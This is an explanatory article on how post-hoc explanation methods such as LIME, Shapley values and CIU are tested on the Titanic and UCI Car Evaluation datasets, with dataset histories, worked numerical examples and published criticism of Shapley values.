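# How post-hoc explanation methods are evaluated on small tabular datasets such as Titanic and UCI Cars

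## The Titanic and Cars datasets and why explanation methods are tested on them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction, produced after training from outside the model and without changing it. Researchers have proposed many methods for producing these explanations and often test them on small tables their readers already know. Two of these are the list of people aboard the Titanic and the UCI Car Evaluation data ("Cars"), which rates 1,728 cars on six properties such as price and safety.

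*Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (Främling, 2023) gives a typical example. Främling trained a model to predict who survived the Titanic and applied it to an eight-year-old boy, nicknamed Johnny D. The model put his chance of survival at 63.6%. Främling then produced bar charts from several explanation methods, with bars for the boy's age, sex, class of travel, fare, port of boarding, and two counts of relatives aboard. A long bar for age means that, according to the method, being eight contributed a lot to the 63.6%. Whether anyone can check that claim, and against what, depends a good deal on the dataset used to train the model.

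Each input column is a feature, and any number that an explanation method assigns to a feature is an attribution, whatever the method means by it. Främling's model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, often several hundred, each grown on a random resample of the rows. The forest's probability is roughly the share of trees that predict survival. A person can follow one tree from top to bottom, but nobody can follow hundreds, so the forest counts as a black-box model. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) uses that term for models whose complexity hides the logic of their internal processes. It also separates local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global explanations, which concern the logic of the whole model. The charts for Johnny D are local, while a ranking of the features by how much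 they matter across everyone aboard would be global.

A what-if plot, also called a ceteris paribus plot, is an explanation tool that needs almost no theory. It shows how the model's output changes when only the boy's age varies, from 0 to 74, and the rest of his record stays the same. Främling (2022), in *Contextual Importance and Utility*, bases his method, CIU, on the same principle. LIME and Shapley values, the two methods he compares it with, calculate their attributions differently.

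### Titanic: several tables under one name

One widely used version of the Titanic data began as a classroom exercise. In June 1994, Donald Bentley gave a workshop of mathematics instructors a table of deaths in an "unusual episode" and asked them to work out what had happened. The table covered 1,323 people, of whom 819 died. Dawson, one of the participants, later used the exercise in his own statistics course, where a student brought in a 1912 book that listed 2,340 people and 1,635 deaths. Dawson went to the archives and concluded that Bentley's figures left out the crew. *The "Unusual Episode" Data Revisited* (Dawson, 1995) presents a replacement dataset based on the British Board of Trade's inquiry report, with 2,201 people and 1,490 deaths. It records each person's class (first, second, third or crew), age (only "adult" or "child"), sex and whether they survived.

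Even these figures are not final. In 1998, after the film had prompted a lot of amateur research, Dawson added a note saying that the official report contained errors, including missing a child in first class who died.

The statistics language R includes a cross-tabulation of 2,201 Titanic observations. An add-on package, *titanic*, supplies individual records from a competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction contests. According to the competition text on HeroX, the organisers disclose the fate of 891 passengers, and entrants must predict the fate of another 418. In machine-learning tutorials, "the Titanic dataset" often means the 891 records, since only those have public labels.

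DALEX, an R package for explaining models, ships a longer list. Its help page, *titanic*, gives 2,207 rows and traces them to another package, stablelearner, with a few changes on the way, such as zeros for the crew's fares. Johnny D comes from a textbook that uses this list, Biecek and Burzykowski's *Explanatory Model Analysis* (2021). Its chapter *Datasets and models* counts 1,317 passengers and 890 crew and describes eight features:

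- gender;
- age in years;
- class, with seven levels, because the crew has four departments;
- port of embarkation;
- home country, with 48 levels;
- fare, from 0 to 512;
- the number of siblings and spouses aboard;
- the number of parents and children aboard.

The chapter fills gaps with simple substitutes. For example, it gives the two people without an age the average age of 30, and the 26 without a fare the average fare for their class. It also swaps the outcome shares, printing 67.8% as the share who survived when it is the share who died.

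Främling reports 2,179 rows for Titanic, 28 fewer than the DALEX list. The number of missing ages plus the number of missing fares is also 28. He may therefore have dropped the incomplete rows, which the textbook filled in, though he does not describe doing so.

The 2,201-row table is the most convenient for finding survival by group. Dawson's *Population at Risk and Death Rates for an Unusual Episode* lists the number of people for each combination of class, age, sex and outcome. Adding these up gives the following numbers of survivors.

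| | Women | Men | Children | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 140 of 144 | 57 of 175 | 6 of 6 | 203 of 325 |
| Second class | 80 of 93 | 14 of 168 | 24 of 24 | 118 of 285 |
| Third class | 76 of 165 | 75 of 462 | 27 of 79 | 178 of 706 |
| Crew | 20 of 23 | 192 of 862 | none aboard | 212 of 885 |
| All | 316 of 425 | 338 of 1,667 | 57 of 109 | 711 of 2,201 |

Of the 470 females aboard, including girls, 344 survived (73%), compared with 367 of the 1,731 males, including boys (21%). The survival rate was 52% among children and 31% among adults. Nearly every analyst who opens this table already attributes the differences in survival to the crew loading "women and children first" and to first-class passengers having cabins closer to the boats. *Datasets and models* gives both explanations, calling the first "most likely" and qualifying the second with "perhaps".

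The counts only partly fit this account. Men in second class survived at a lower rate than men in third (8% against 16%), so a better class did not help everybody. In third class, girls survived at almost the same rate as women (14 of 31 against 76 of 165), while boys survived at a higher rate than men (13 of 48 against 75 of 462). Being a child therefore seems to have helped boys in third class but made no visible difference to girls. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. An explanation that shows age as a single bar combines these different effects into one number.

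None of these tables records causes such as where a cabin was, who stood near which boat, or what an officer ordered. An analyst infers the evacuation rule from the pattern in the data and from outside sources, which have their own bias. Dawson reports, citing the inquiry, that witnesses tended to overstate the number of women and children saved and understate the number of crew in the boats, and he suspects that some later sources repeated these errors.

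Sex alone also predicts most outcomes in the table. The rule "females live, males die" is right for 1,708 of the 2,201 people, or 78%. Främling's random forest, with seven features, reached 81.1% on held-out rows of his version of the dataset. The two figures come from different tables and are only roughly comparable, but the gap is small. Putting sex near the top of a global ranking is therefore an easy test for an explanation method to pass.

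### Cars: a table made from a rule

No buyer ever rated the cars in Cars. Marko Bohanec and Vladislav Rajkovič wrote a small decision model in the 1980s to demonstrate DEX, their software for building such models. The data came later. Bohanec (1997), in *Car Evaluation Database*, explains that the rows "completely cover the attribute space", meaning that every possible combination of feature values appears exactly once, with the verdict that the decision model gives it. The features and their values, as UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Car Evaluation* (1997) lists them, are:

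- buying price: very high, high, medium, low;
- maintenance price: very high, high, medium, low;
- doors: 2, 3, 4, 5 or more;
- persons: 2, 4, more;
- luggage boot: small, medium, big;
- safety: low, medium, high.

The table has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 rows, one for each combination of attribute values. The verdict is unacceptable for 1,210 cars (70%), acceptable for 384 (22%), good for 69 and very good for 65 (about 4% each).

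The rule derives the verdict from the six features through three intermediate concepts. Buying price and maintenance price determine overall price. Doors, persons and luggage boot determine comfort. Comfort and safety determine technical quality, and overall price and technical quality determine the verdict. Bohanec (1997) publishes the four lookup tables that define these steps, with 16, 36, 12 and 16 rows, so the whole rule fits on a page. The last table is shown below.

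| Technical quality | Low price | Medium price | High price | Very high price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | unacceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Satisfactory | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Good | good | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Very good | very good | very good | acceptable | unacceptable |

A car with a medium buying price, low maintenance cost, four doors, four seats, a medium boot and high safety gets a low overall price from the first lookup. The comfort table gives "good", which with high safety makes the technical quality very good, and the verdict is "very good". With medium safety, the technical quality drops to good and the verdict to "good". With low safety, the technical quality is poor and the car is unacceptable at any price. Anyone can do this on paper for any car in the table, and it is in effect a what-if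 plot of the rule itself. *Example*, a page of the DEX software's documentation, has much the same check for a version of the car model, listing how the verdict changes when each property moves one step up or down.

The class counts also follow from the lookup tables. A car is "good" only when its technical quality is good and its overall price is low. Of the 108 combinations of doors, persons, boot and safety, 23 give good technical quality. Of the 16 combinations of the two prices, three give a low overall price. This makes 23 × 3 = 69 "good" cars, which matches the published data exactly, as do the counts for the other three classes.

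Low safety or room for only two persons makes a car's technical quality poor, and the car unacceptable, whatever its other attributes. These two values account for 960 of the 1,210 unacceptable cars. Any decent attribution method should therefore rank safety and persons near the top globally. This expectation rests on a published rule, unlike the matching expectation about sex on the Titanic.

Bohanec and his co-donor Blaž Zupan recommended the Cars data for structure discovery, the task of recovering the hidden concepts from the flat table, and Bohanec records that a program called HINT completely reconstructed the original hierarchy. The known structure also makes Cars useful for testing explanation methods, though the donors did not have that use in mind. A known rule generated every label, so a researcher who disputes an attribution can consult the rule's lookup tables. Titanic has no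 such reference because its rows record events whose causes people know only in part, so the researcher has to argue about history or about the model. However, the Cars tables describe how the labels arose, and a random forest trained on part of the 1,728 rows may have learned something slightly different.

### Why researchers choose such tables, and what it costs them

It is hard to estimate how often explanation papers use Titanic or Cars, because the recent reviews count types of data and types of evaluation rather than named datasets. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that tables were the most common type of data in its field, with 35 papers, compared with 27 that used images and 12 that used time series, but this is only indirect evidence about Titanic and Cars. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability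 with Humans* (2025) searched titles and abstracts for signs of human participants, scored the 253 papers it found, and estimated that 0.7% of the explainable-AI literature offers evidence from a human evaluation. If that is even roughly right, nearly all papers must rely on something other than human evaluation. Some use what Bodria and colleagues call functionally-grounded metrics, which are formal scores that stand in for human judges. Some use worked examples that author and reader can inspect together, which is easier with a familiar table.

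Explanation methods are still tested on small tables. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) uses six, ranging from 128 rows of football data to 6,172 rows of Compas data. It trains a random forest on each and explains 30 held-out cases per table. The six do not include Titanic or Cars, but they were chosen for the familiar reason that their features mean something to a reader.

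The most obvious reason to test on Titanic and Cars is that they have few features. Exact Shapley values require the model's expected output for every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. Främling, Westberg and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values*, name this exponential growth as the method's main challenge. The six features of Cars have 2⁶ = 64 subsets, and the seven that Främling used on Titanic have 128. The Ames housing data, another common test table, has 80 features and therefore about 1.2 × 10²⁴ subsets. On Cars, a researcher can compute the exact Shapley values and measure the error of an approximation. That doesn't show how large the error would be with 80 features, where researchers have to rely on the approximation because they can't compute the exact values. Researchers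 don't always compute exact values even when they can. Främling, for example, estimated the Shapley values on Titanic by sampling, although a laptop could have handled all 128 subsets.

A small table also lets people check an explanation by eye. Any car in Cars has only 15 possible single-feature changes, so 16 calls to the model are enough to draw all of its what-if plots. But these plots vary one feature at a time, so they can miss the effect of features that matter together. For example, 192 cars have both low safety and room for only two people, and under the rule either one makes a car unacceptable. Changing any one feature leaves the rating the same, so all six what-if plots of the rule are flat, even though these two features fully determine the rating.

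Titanic's features depend on one another, so an explanation method may need predictions for unrealistic people. For example, a what-if plot over the seven classes in the DALEX list requires a prediction for an eight-year-old member of the engineering crew who paid 72 pounds for his ticket. Nobody like that was aboard, and the crew's fares are all zero, so the model's output is guesswork. *Explainable Machine Learning through Contextual Importance and Utility*, the documentation for the Python CIU package py-ciu, acknowledges this dependence. In Cars, the features are independent by construction because every combination occurs exactly once. A method can therefore do well on Cars without being tested on dependent features, which are common in the tables people use in practice.

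Then there is the story. Dawson gave the anonymous table to a large class of first- and second-year students, mostly in psychology, and it took about five minutes before one of them asked, "Was it the Titanic?" An author who uses this data can skip a page of background, and the reader can form an opinion of a bar chart at once. The opinion, however, is about the ship, and the chart is about a model. *Datasets and models* fits four models to the same 2,207 rows and obtains four quite different survival probabilities for Johnny D:

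| Model | Probability of survival |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) | 0.77 |
| Gradient boosting (trees grown in sequence, each correcting the last) | 0.66 |
| Random forest | 0.42 |
| Support vector machine (a boundary fitted between the two classes) | 0.22 |

A reader who knows the Titanic story, and knows that all five first-class boys in the Board of Trade figures survived, expects age to raise the boy's chance of survival. The support vector machine gives him a lower chance than the 32% average for everyone aboard. Such a reader might well think that an accurate explanation of the model is wrong and an inaccurate one is right.

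A smaller reason to use Titanic is that it mixes data types, which Cars does not. Age and fare are numbers, the relatives are counts, and sex, class and port are categories, so one table tests several parts of a method's code. Preparing mixed data can also change what a method explains. The Python code in *Datasets and models* turns each category into its own column before training, so the seven features become 17 columns. A method applied after that step returns 17 attributions, seven of them for class. Every feature in Cars is a category with a natural order (low, medium, high), and the tester has to decide whether to preserve that order in the model's input.

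Convenience is probably the main reason explanation methods are tested on these datasets. R includes a Titanic table, and explanation software tends to use the data in its demonstrations. KNIME's *Model Interpretability, Titanic* runs SHAP, Shapley values and LIME side by side on a Titanic random forest. Shapash, a Python library for presenting explanations, has a LIME tutorial that uses the Titanic data, and py-ciu has a Titanic notebook alongside its notebooks for Boston and Ames house prices and for the Iris flowers. Anyone can rerun these examples, which is very useful, but the software comes with a particular version of the data, which someone may have cleaned, and that version often goes unmentioned.

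Researchers also choose these datasets because earlier work used them. Främling chose Johnny D because the textbook had already analysed him. Reusing a published case lets readers compare explanations across papers without learning a new example, but only if the case stays the same, and Johnny D's port of embarkation varies between sources. In *Datasets and models*, he boards at Southampton. In ModelOriented's *Data for Titanic survival*, a DALEX tutorial, an eight-year-old boy in first class boards at Cherbourg, as does Johnny D in a lecture slide by Främling that shows his Shapley values.

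## What LIME, Shapley values and CIU compute

Främling's charts for Johnny D all have one bar per feature, but bar length means something different in each. LIME reports the coefficients of a small linear model. A Shapley value is the feature's share of the difference between the prediction for Johnny D and the average prediction. CIU gives two numbers, one for how much a feature could change the output and one for how favourable its current value is.

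### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It imitates the black box with a simpler model that only has to be accurate near one case. The procedure is:

1. Generate artificial cases by changing the feature values of the case to explain.
2. Run the black box f on each artificial case.
3. Give each artificial case z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, commonly exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
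4. Fit a linear model g by minimising the weighted squared error, Σ weight(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², usually with a cap on the number of features.
5. Report the coefficients of g.

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) gives the usual interpretation, that features with large coefficients are important for that prediction. The software also prints R², a fit score that measures the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the linear model reproduces. A score of 1 means that the linear model matches the black box perfectly within the neighbourhood, and a score near 0 means that the coefficients describe very little of the black box's behaviour there.

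On tabular data, the common LIME packages by default divide each numeric feature into four bins with equal numbers of rows. For each of these features, the linear model's only input is whether an artificial case falls in the same bin as the original. The coefficient is therefore roughly the average output inside the bin minus the average output outside it, rather than a slope. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) objects that using yes-or-no inputs to imitate a function of continuous ones is not true function approximation.

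Främling's 2022 paper reports low LIME fit scores that probably result from binning rather than from any difficulty in imitating the function. He ran LIME on y = 0.3x1 + 0.7x2, which a linear model ought to imitate perfectly, and got a fit score of 0.5 at the point (0.7, 0.8) and only 0.06 at (0.5, 0.5). His only explanation is "for some reason". If the features are uniform on 0 to 1 and LIME uses four bins, x2 = 0.8 lies in the top bin, where x2 averages 0.875, against 0.375 in the other three. The coefficient for x2 should then be about 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the paper reports 0.331. The value x2 = 0.5 lies at the upper edge of the second bin, which gives a coefficient of about −0.12, and the paper reports −0.097. Ignoring LIME's distance weights, the expected fit scores are 0.48 and 0.06, close to the reported ones.

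Främling also finds it unclear what reference level LIME uses. When LIME bins the features, the reference level is the intercept of the fitted linear model, which is its prediction for a case that falls outside the bin of the case being explained on every feature.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. In an explanation, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The calculation needs a value function v(S), which gives the expected output when only the features in the subset S are known. This is normally the average prediction when no features are known, which serves as the reference level, and it is the actual output f(x) when all of them are known.

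Learning feature i after the features in S changes the expectation by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the marginal contribution of i. This can depend on what S already contains, so the Shapley value φᵢ is a weighted average over every subset that leaves i out:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features and |S| is the number in the subset S. The weight is the fraction of all feature orderings in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. With four features, the weight is 1/4 for the empty subset, 1/12 for each of the three subsets of one feature and the three subsets of two, and 1/4 for the subset of three. The weights for each subset size add up to 1/4, so every size counts equally. *WeightedSHAP* questions this choice, because small and large subsets may not be equally informative.

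The attributions always add up to the prediction minus the reference level, φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − v(∅). This property is called additivity, or local accuracy in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) notes that Saabas values, which are computed for decision trees, also have this property, even though they don't average over all orders.

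Lundberg and Lee add two more conditions. Missingness requires a missing feature to have an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every subset as before. They prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind that meet all three conditions. The proof takes v as given, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the choice of v matters a great deal.

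The model needs a value for every feature, so the value function must fill in the features outside S. An interventional value function draws these values from the data regardless of the values in S, while a conditional one draws them from their distribution given the values in S. For example, if S includes the passenger class of a Titanic passenger who travelled first class, the interventional version may still give him a third-class fare, while the conditional version gives him a first-class fare.

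Interventional and conditional Shapley values can differ on whether a feature contributes at all. Suppose a model returns x1 and ignores x2, in data where x2 always equals x1 and both are uniform on 0 to 1. For a case with both at 0.9, the output is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 above average. The interventional values are 0.4 for x1 and 0 for x2, while the conditional values are 0.2 each, since knowing either feature reveals the output. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the code uses would prefer the interventional values, and an auditor looking for a proxy for a protected characteristic might prefer the conditional ones.

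In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call the choice between conditional and interventional Shapley values a catch-22. Conditional values require a model of how all the features depend on one another, which is often harder to build than the explanation itself. Interventional values require predictions for impossible cases. For example, if a table has a column x3 = x1 × x2, the method will change x3 without changing x1 or x2, which produces rows unlike any in the black box's training data.

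The name SHAP alone doesn't show which version someone has used. According to Kumar and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations, but their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, assumes independent features and so estimates something close to the interventional version. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional function the most common one and cites Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper for it.

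KernelSHAP is closely related to LIME. Han and colleagues show that both fit a linear model to the black box by minimising squared error, but weight the artificial cases differently. LIME gives more weight to cases that keep most of the original values, while KernelSHAP gives more weight to those that keep nearly all or nearly none. With KernelSHAP's weights, the coefficients of the linear model are Shapley values.

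### CIU

CIU comes from multi-attribute utility theory, which scores an option as a weighted sum of how good it is on each attribute. Främling explains the idea with a student's average grade. The credits for a course are its importance, and the student's grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is its utility. Influence can be calculated only by choosing a reference group, such as the other students in the same year, and comparing where the student did better or worse.

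A black box has no list of credits, so CIU reads the equivalent off the what-if plot. Let y be the output for the case, and let ymin and ymax be the lowest and highest outputs on one feature's plot. Then:

- importance = (ymax − ymin) / (full output range)
- utility = (y − ymin) / (ymax − ymin)
- influence = importance × (utility − 0.5)

When the output is a probability, its full range is 1. For a quantity such as a house price, Främling (2024), in *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python*, calculates the range from the lowest and highest values in the training data. Utility as written assumes that a high output is good, so a buyer who wants a cheap house would reverse the scale.

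To find ymin and ymax, the software tries every value of a categorical feature. For a numeric feature, it tries the two extremes and then random values in between, with 100 samples by default. If the output only rises or only falls with the feature, the extremes alone give the exact ymin and ymax.

Främling's 2022 paper doubles influence so that its scale runs from −1 to 1. Readers need to check which version a table contains. Främling's 2023 paper defines influence without the doubling. Its values for an artificial nonlinear function match that definition, but its values for Johnny D are twice what the definition gives. The value for his age is 0.508, slightly above the paper's stated maximum of 0.5.

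Because CIU relies on what-if plots, it can miss features when either one alone is enough to produce the output, as it would for the 192 cars with low safety and only two seats. Främling gives the example of a logical OR, which outputs 1 if either of two inputs is 1. When both inputs are 1, changing either alone has no effect, so both have an importance of 0, and their utilities are 0 divided by 0. If each input is 1 half the time, the average output is 0.75, and the Shapley values are 0.125 for each input. CIU can detect the effect through the pair's joint importance, which is 1, but the user has to know which pair to ask about.

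### Permutation importance

LIME, Shapley values and CIU each explain a model's output for one case, whereas permutation importance, the usual global measure, is based on the model's errors on a whole dataset. It shuffles the values in one column and records how much the prediction error increases. If the model ignores the column, the error stays the same. Leo Breiman proposed permutation importance in 2001 together with random forests.

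Permutation importance measures how much a feature contributes to the model's accuracy, so it requires the true labels, which the three local methods don't. A feature that changes the predictions a lot without making them more accurate can score close to zero. Shuffling a feature's values also creates the same kind of impossible rows as interventional Shapley values.

People often average local attributions to get global ones, for instance by taking the mean absolute Shapley value over many cases. Främling thinks it questionable to estimate importance from influences this way and averages CIU's importances instead.

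### One linear model worked through

Främling's 2023 paper tests the methods on a function simple enough to check by hand:

f = 0.4x1 + 0.3x2 + 0.2x3 + 0.1x4

Let the features be independent and uniform on 0 to 1. The output then also ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. For the case (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1), the output is 0.36 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.62.

CIU holds the other three features fixed while it varies x1. Those features contribute 0.26, so the output ranges from 0.26 when x1 is 0 to 0.66 when x1 is 1. The importance of x1 is 0.40 and its utility is (0.62 − 0.26) / 0.40 = 0.9.

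The Shapley calculation for x1 starts from the average output, 0.5. Learning that x1 is 0.9 raises the expected output to 0.66, a gain of 0.16. If we already know that x4 is 0.1, the expected output rises from 0.46 to 0.62, also a gain of 0.16. In a linear model with independent features, the gain is the same for all eight subsets of the other three features, so the Shapley formula reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, here 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5).

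| | x1 = 0.9 | x2 = 0.5 | x3 = 0.5 | x4 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output range when only this feature changes | 0.26 to 0.66 | 0.47 to 0.77 | 0.52 to 0.72 | 0.61 to 0.71 |
| CIU importance | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| CIU utility | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| CIU influence | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
| CIU influence, doubled variant | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Shapley value | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
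| LIME coefficient, raw values | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| LIME coefficient, four bins | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Permutation importance, scaled to sum to 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.12, which is 0.62 − 0.5. CIU's plain influences equal them here only because each feature's average is in the middle of its range and the full output range is 1. If the average of x1 were 0.8, its Shapley value would drop to 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. CIU's influence would still be 0.16, because it depends on the ends of the range and not on the average.

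LIME produces two quite different rows from the same function. With raw values it recovers the weights, so here it measures importance. With bins it behaves more like a measure of influence, but oddly gives x2 at 0.5 the same −0.05 as x4 at 0.1. Moving x2 from 0.5 to 0.51 puts it in the next bin and changes its value from −0.05 to +0.05, although the output rises by only 0.003.

Permutation importance matches the weights when it uses mean absolute error. With squared error, the scores are proportional to the squares of the weights, so the scaled values are 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03.

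Raising x2 to 1 increases the output by 0.15, the most that changing any single feature can add. Raising x1 to 1 adds only 0.04, because x1 is already near its maximum. These gains equal importance × (1 − utility), but they can't be calculated from the Shapley values, which make x1 look important and x2 irrelevant. For example, x1's Shapley value of 0.16 could come from a weight of 0.4 and a value 0.4 above average, or from a weight of 0.8 and a value 0.2 above average.

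### When every feature is average

When all four features are 0.5, the output equals the average, 0.5. Every Shapley value and every CIU influence is then zero, but the CIU importances are still 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each utility is 0.5.

Främling treats an average case of a linear function as strong evidence against influence. He writes that Shapley values "fail in producing any explanation" for it, and his 2024 paper calls the result a "null explanation". The model uses all four features, and x1 matters four times as much as x4, but an influence chart shows neither fact. Plotting software can also stretch the axis until small sampling errors look like real influence.

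The reply is that zero is the right answer to the question a Shapley value addresses. Kumar and colleagues, who criticize the method, describe a set of Shapley values as answers to "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average prediction. If the prediction equals the average because every feature has its average value, a score of 0.4 for x1 would indicate a difference that does not exist.

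The reply is sound for influence as a concept, but it doesn't resolve Främling's practical complaint. A zero bar can mean that the model ignores the feature, that the feature has an average value, or that positive and negative contributions cancel out. A user who reads the chart as one of importance will conclude in all three cases that the feature doesn't matter. CIU has a different limitation, because it gives x1 an importance of 0.4 whether x1 varies widely from case to case or is 0.5 for nearly everyone, so it doesn't show whether the case is unusual.

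Two measures of influence can differ in sign without either being wrong. Främling's nonlinear test function includes the term x3², which equals 0.348 in his test case, where x3 = 0.59. This is slightly above the term's average over the training data, about 0.342, so the Shapley value he reports is positive, at +0.011. But it is well below 0.5, the middle of the term's range, so CIU's influence is negative, at −0.049. LIME gives +0.095, close to the 0.08 expected from comparing the third of four bins with the rest.

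In the 2024 paper, Främling replaces CIU's reference value of 0.5 with 0.404, the average survival probability on the Titanic, to match the reference value SHAP uses. But CIU applies that number to each feature's own range. For a feature that can move the probability of survival from 0.50 to 0.70, a utility of 0.404 corresponds to a probability of 0.58, so the two methods still compare the case with different survival probabilities.

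LIME, Shapley values and CIU therefore measure different things, so a difference between their bar charts doesn't by itself show an error. A result is wrong if it departs from its method's own definition, as a Shapley value of −0.1 for x3 above would. Han and colleagues reach a similar view for LIME, KernelSHAP and six related methods. They prove that when the simple model can't reproduce the black box exactly, an explanation that fits one neighbourhood well always fits some other neighbourhood badly, so there is no point in looking for the best explanation without saying where it has to hold. Which result counts as correct also depends on what an evaluator ought to measure, which is a separate matter.

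### Are Shapley values a measure of importance?

Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are not generally suitable measures of feature importance, partly because of how they treat overlapping features. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if A and B are both 1, and each is independently 1 half the time. When both are 1, the prediction exceeds the average by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each feature gets 0.375. If we add a column C that copies B and use conditional expectations, A gets 0.417 while B and C get 0.167 each. The predictions haven't changed, but A now looks two and a half times as important as B. The reported values therefore depend on whether the analyst removes redundant columns before computing them.

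They also question an axiom behind the uniqueness of Shapley values in game theory. This axiom shares the name additivity, but it requires the attributions for the sum of two games to equal the sum of the attributions for each. This is natural for a linear model. For a product of independent features that each average zero, it leads to an equal split whatever the values are. With features at 10, 1 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each feature gets one third. Yet if each feature can range from −10 to 10, changing only the first moves the output between −1 and 1, while changing only the last moves it between −100 and 100. The equal split is defensible because the expected output is zero until all three values are known, but it is a poor guide to what happens if a value changes.

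Another of their examples has a single feature x, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model 2 − (x − 1)². At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the Shapley value is +2. A person given this score might think that a higher x would raise the output, but any change from 1 lowers it. CIU's utility would be 1 here, which at least shows that the output is already at its maximum. Kumar and colleagues add that the average prediction is a strange baseline, because the data may contain no case with that prediction.

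These examples show that a Shapley value is a bad substitute for importance when importance means how far a feature can move the output. It may still work as a measure of influence, and the authors accept that it has a clear interpretation in some narrow settings.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) goes further than earlier criticism, showing that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and non-zero for an irrelevant one. It uses a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would become insufficient if any feature were removed. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability is "fundamentally flawed".

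*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example in which an irrelevant feature gets a higher Shapley value than the feature that determines the output. Two features, x1 and x2, take the values 0 and 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The output is 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, the output is 1.5 if x2 = 1 and −0.5 if x2 = 0. For the case (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so x2 is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75. Learning x1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, a gain of 0.25. Learning x1 after x2 lowers it from 1.25 to 1, a loss of 0.25. The two changes cancel, so x1 gets a Shapley value of 0, while x2 gets 0.25.

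An obvious objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that advocates of Shapley values have claimed more for them, notably that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a value of zero. This reply is only partly convincing. When x1 is 1, x2 has no effect on the output, but when x1 is unknown, x2 does change the expected output, and the Shapley axiom uses "influence" in this second sense. The example is therefore better evidence that people easily misread Shapley values than that the advocates' claim is false.

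Later criticism of Shapley values is milder. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) both attribute the problem to the value function rather than to Shapley's formula. Létoffé and colleagues replace the expected output with a function that is 1 if a subset of features is sufficient and 0 if it is not. In their example, x1 then gets 1 and x2 gets 0. For the logical OR with both inputs at 1, each input gets 0.5, whereas CIU gives both an importance of 0. However, the corrected scores no longer add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, and they have no sign to show whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

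Létoffé and colleagues also compared the feature rankings from the corrected scores with those from the SHAP software on eleven datasets. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top three features. They report "essentially no correlation", but the average overlap varies more than this suggests, from 0.00 on images of handwritten digits to 0.37 on the Adult income data and 0.84 on Iris, which has only four features to rank.

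## What the published tests on Titanic and Cars did and found

Most of the published Titanic tests explain a single prediction, the survival chance of an eight-year-old boy in first class. Främling wrote or co-wrote most of these tests and also developed CIU, the method that comes out best. Several of the conclusions look different when checked against the papers' own numbers.

### Two criteria and a boy with a 61% chance

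Främling and colleagues tested CIU, Shapley values and LIME on the Iris, Boston house prices and Titanic datasets, using two criteria. First, an explanation should be "rational and in line with the output value", meaning that if the output is high, the influences together should be strongly positive. Second, it should match the model's observed behaviour. Neither criterion has a score or a threshold. They judged the explanations by eye, comparing the bar charts with the prediction and with what-if plots.

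On Titanic they trained a random forest, which predicted a 0.606 probability that the boy would survive. They expected "dominantly positive influence" on survival and found it in CIU's chart. The Shapley values were almost all positive, which made them doubt that Shapley values meet the first criterion. They also judged that Shapley values fail the second, because the influence of age looked "by far over-estimated" compared with its what-if plot. In LIME's chart, being male had the longest bar. They don't explicitly say whether LIME meets the criteria on Titanic, but they judged that it fails one criterion on Iris and the other on Boston.

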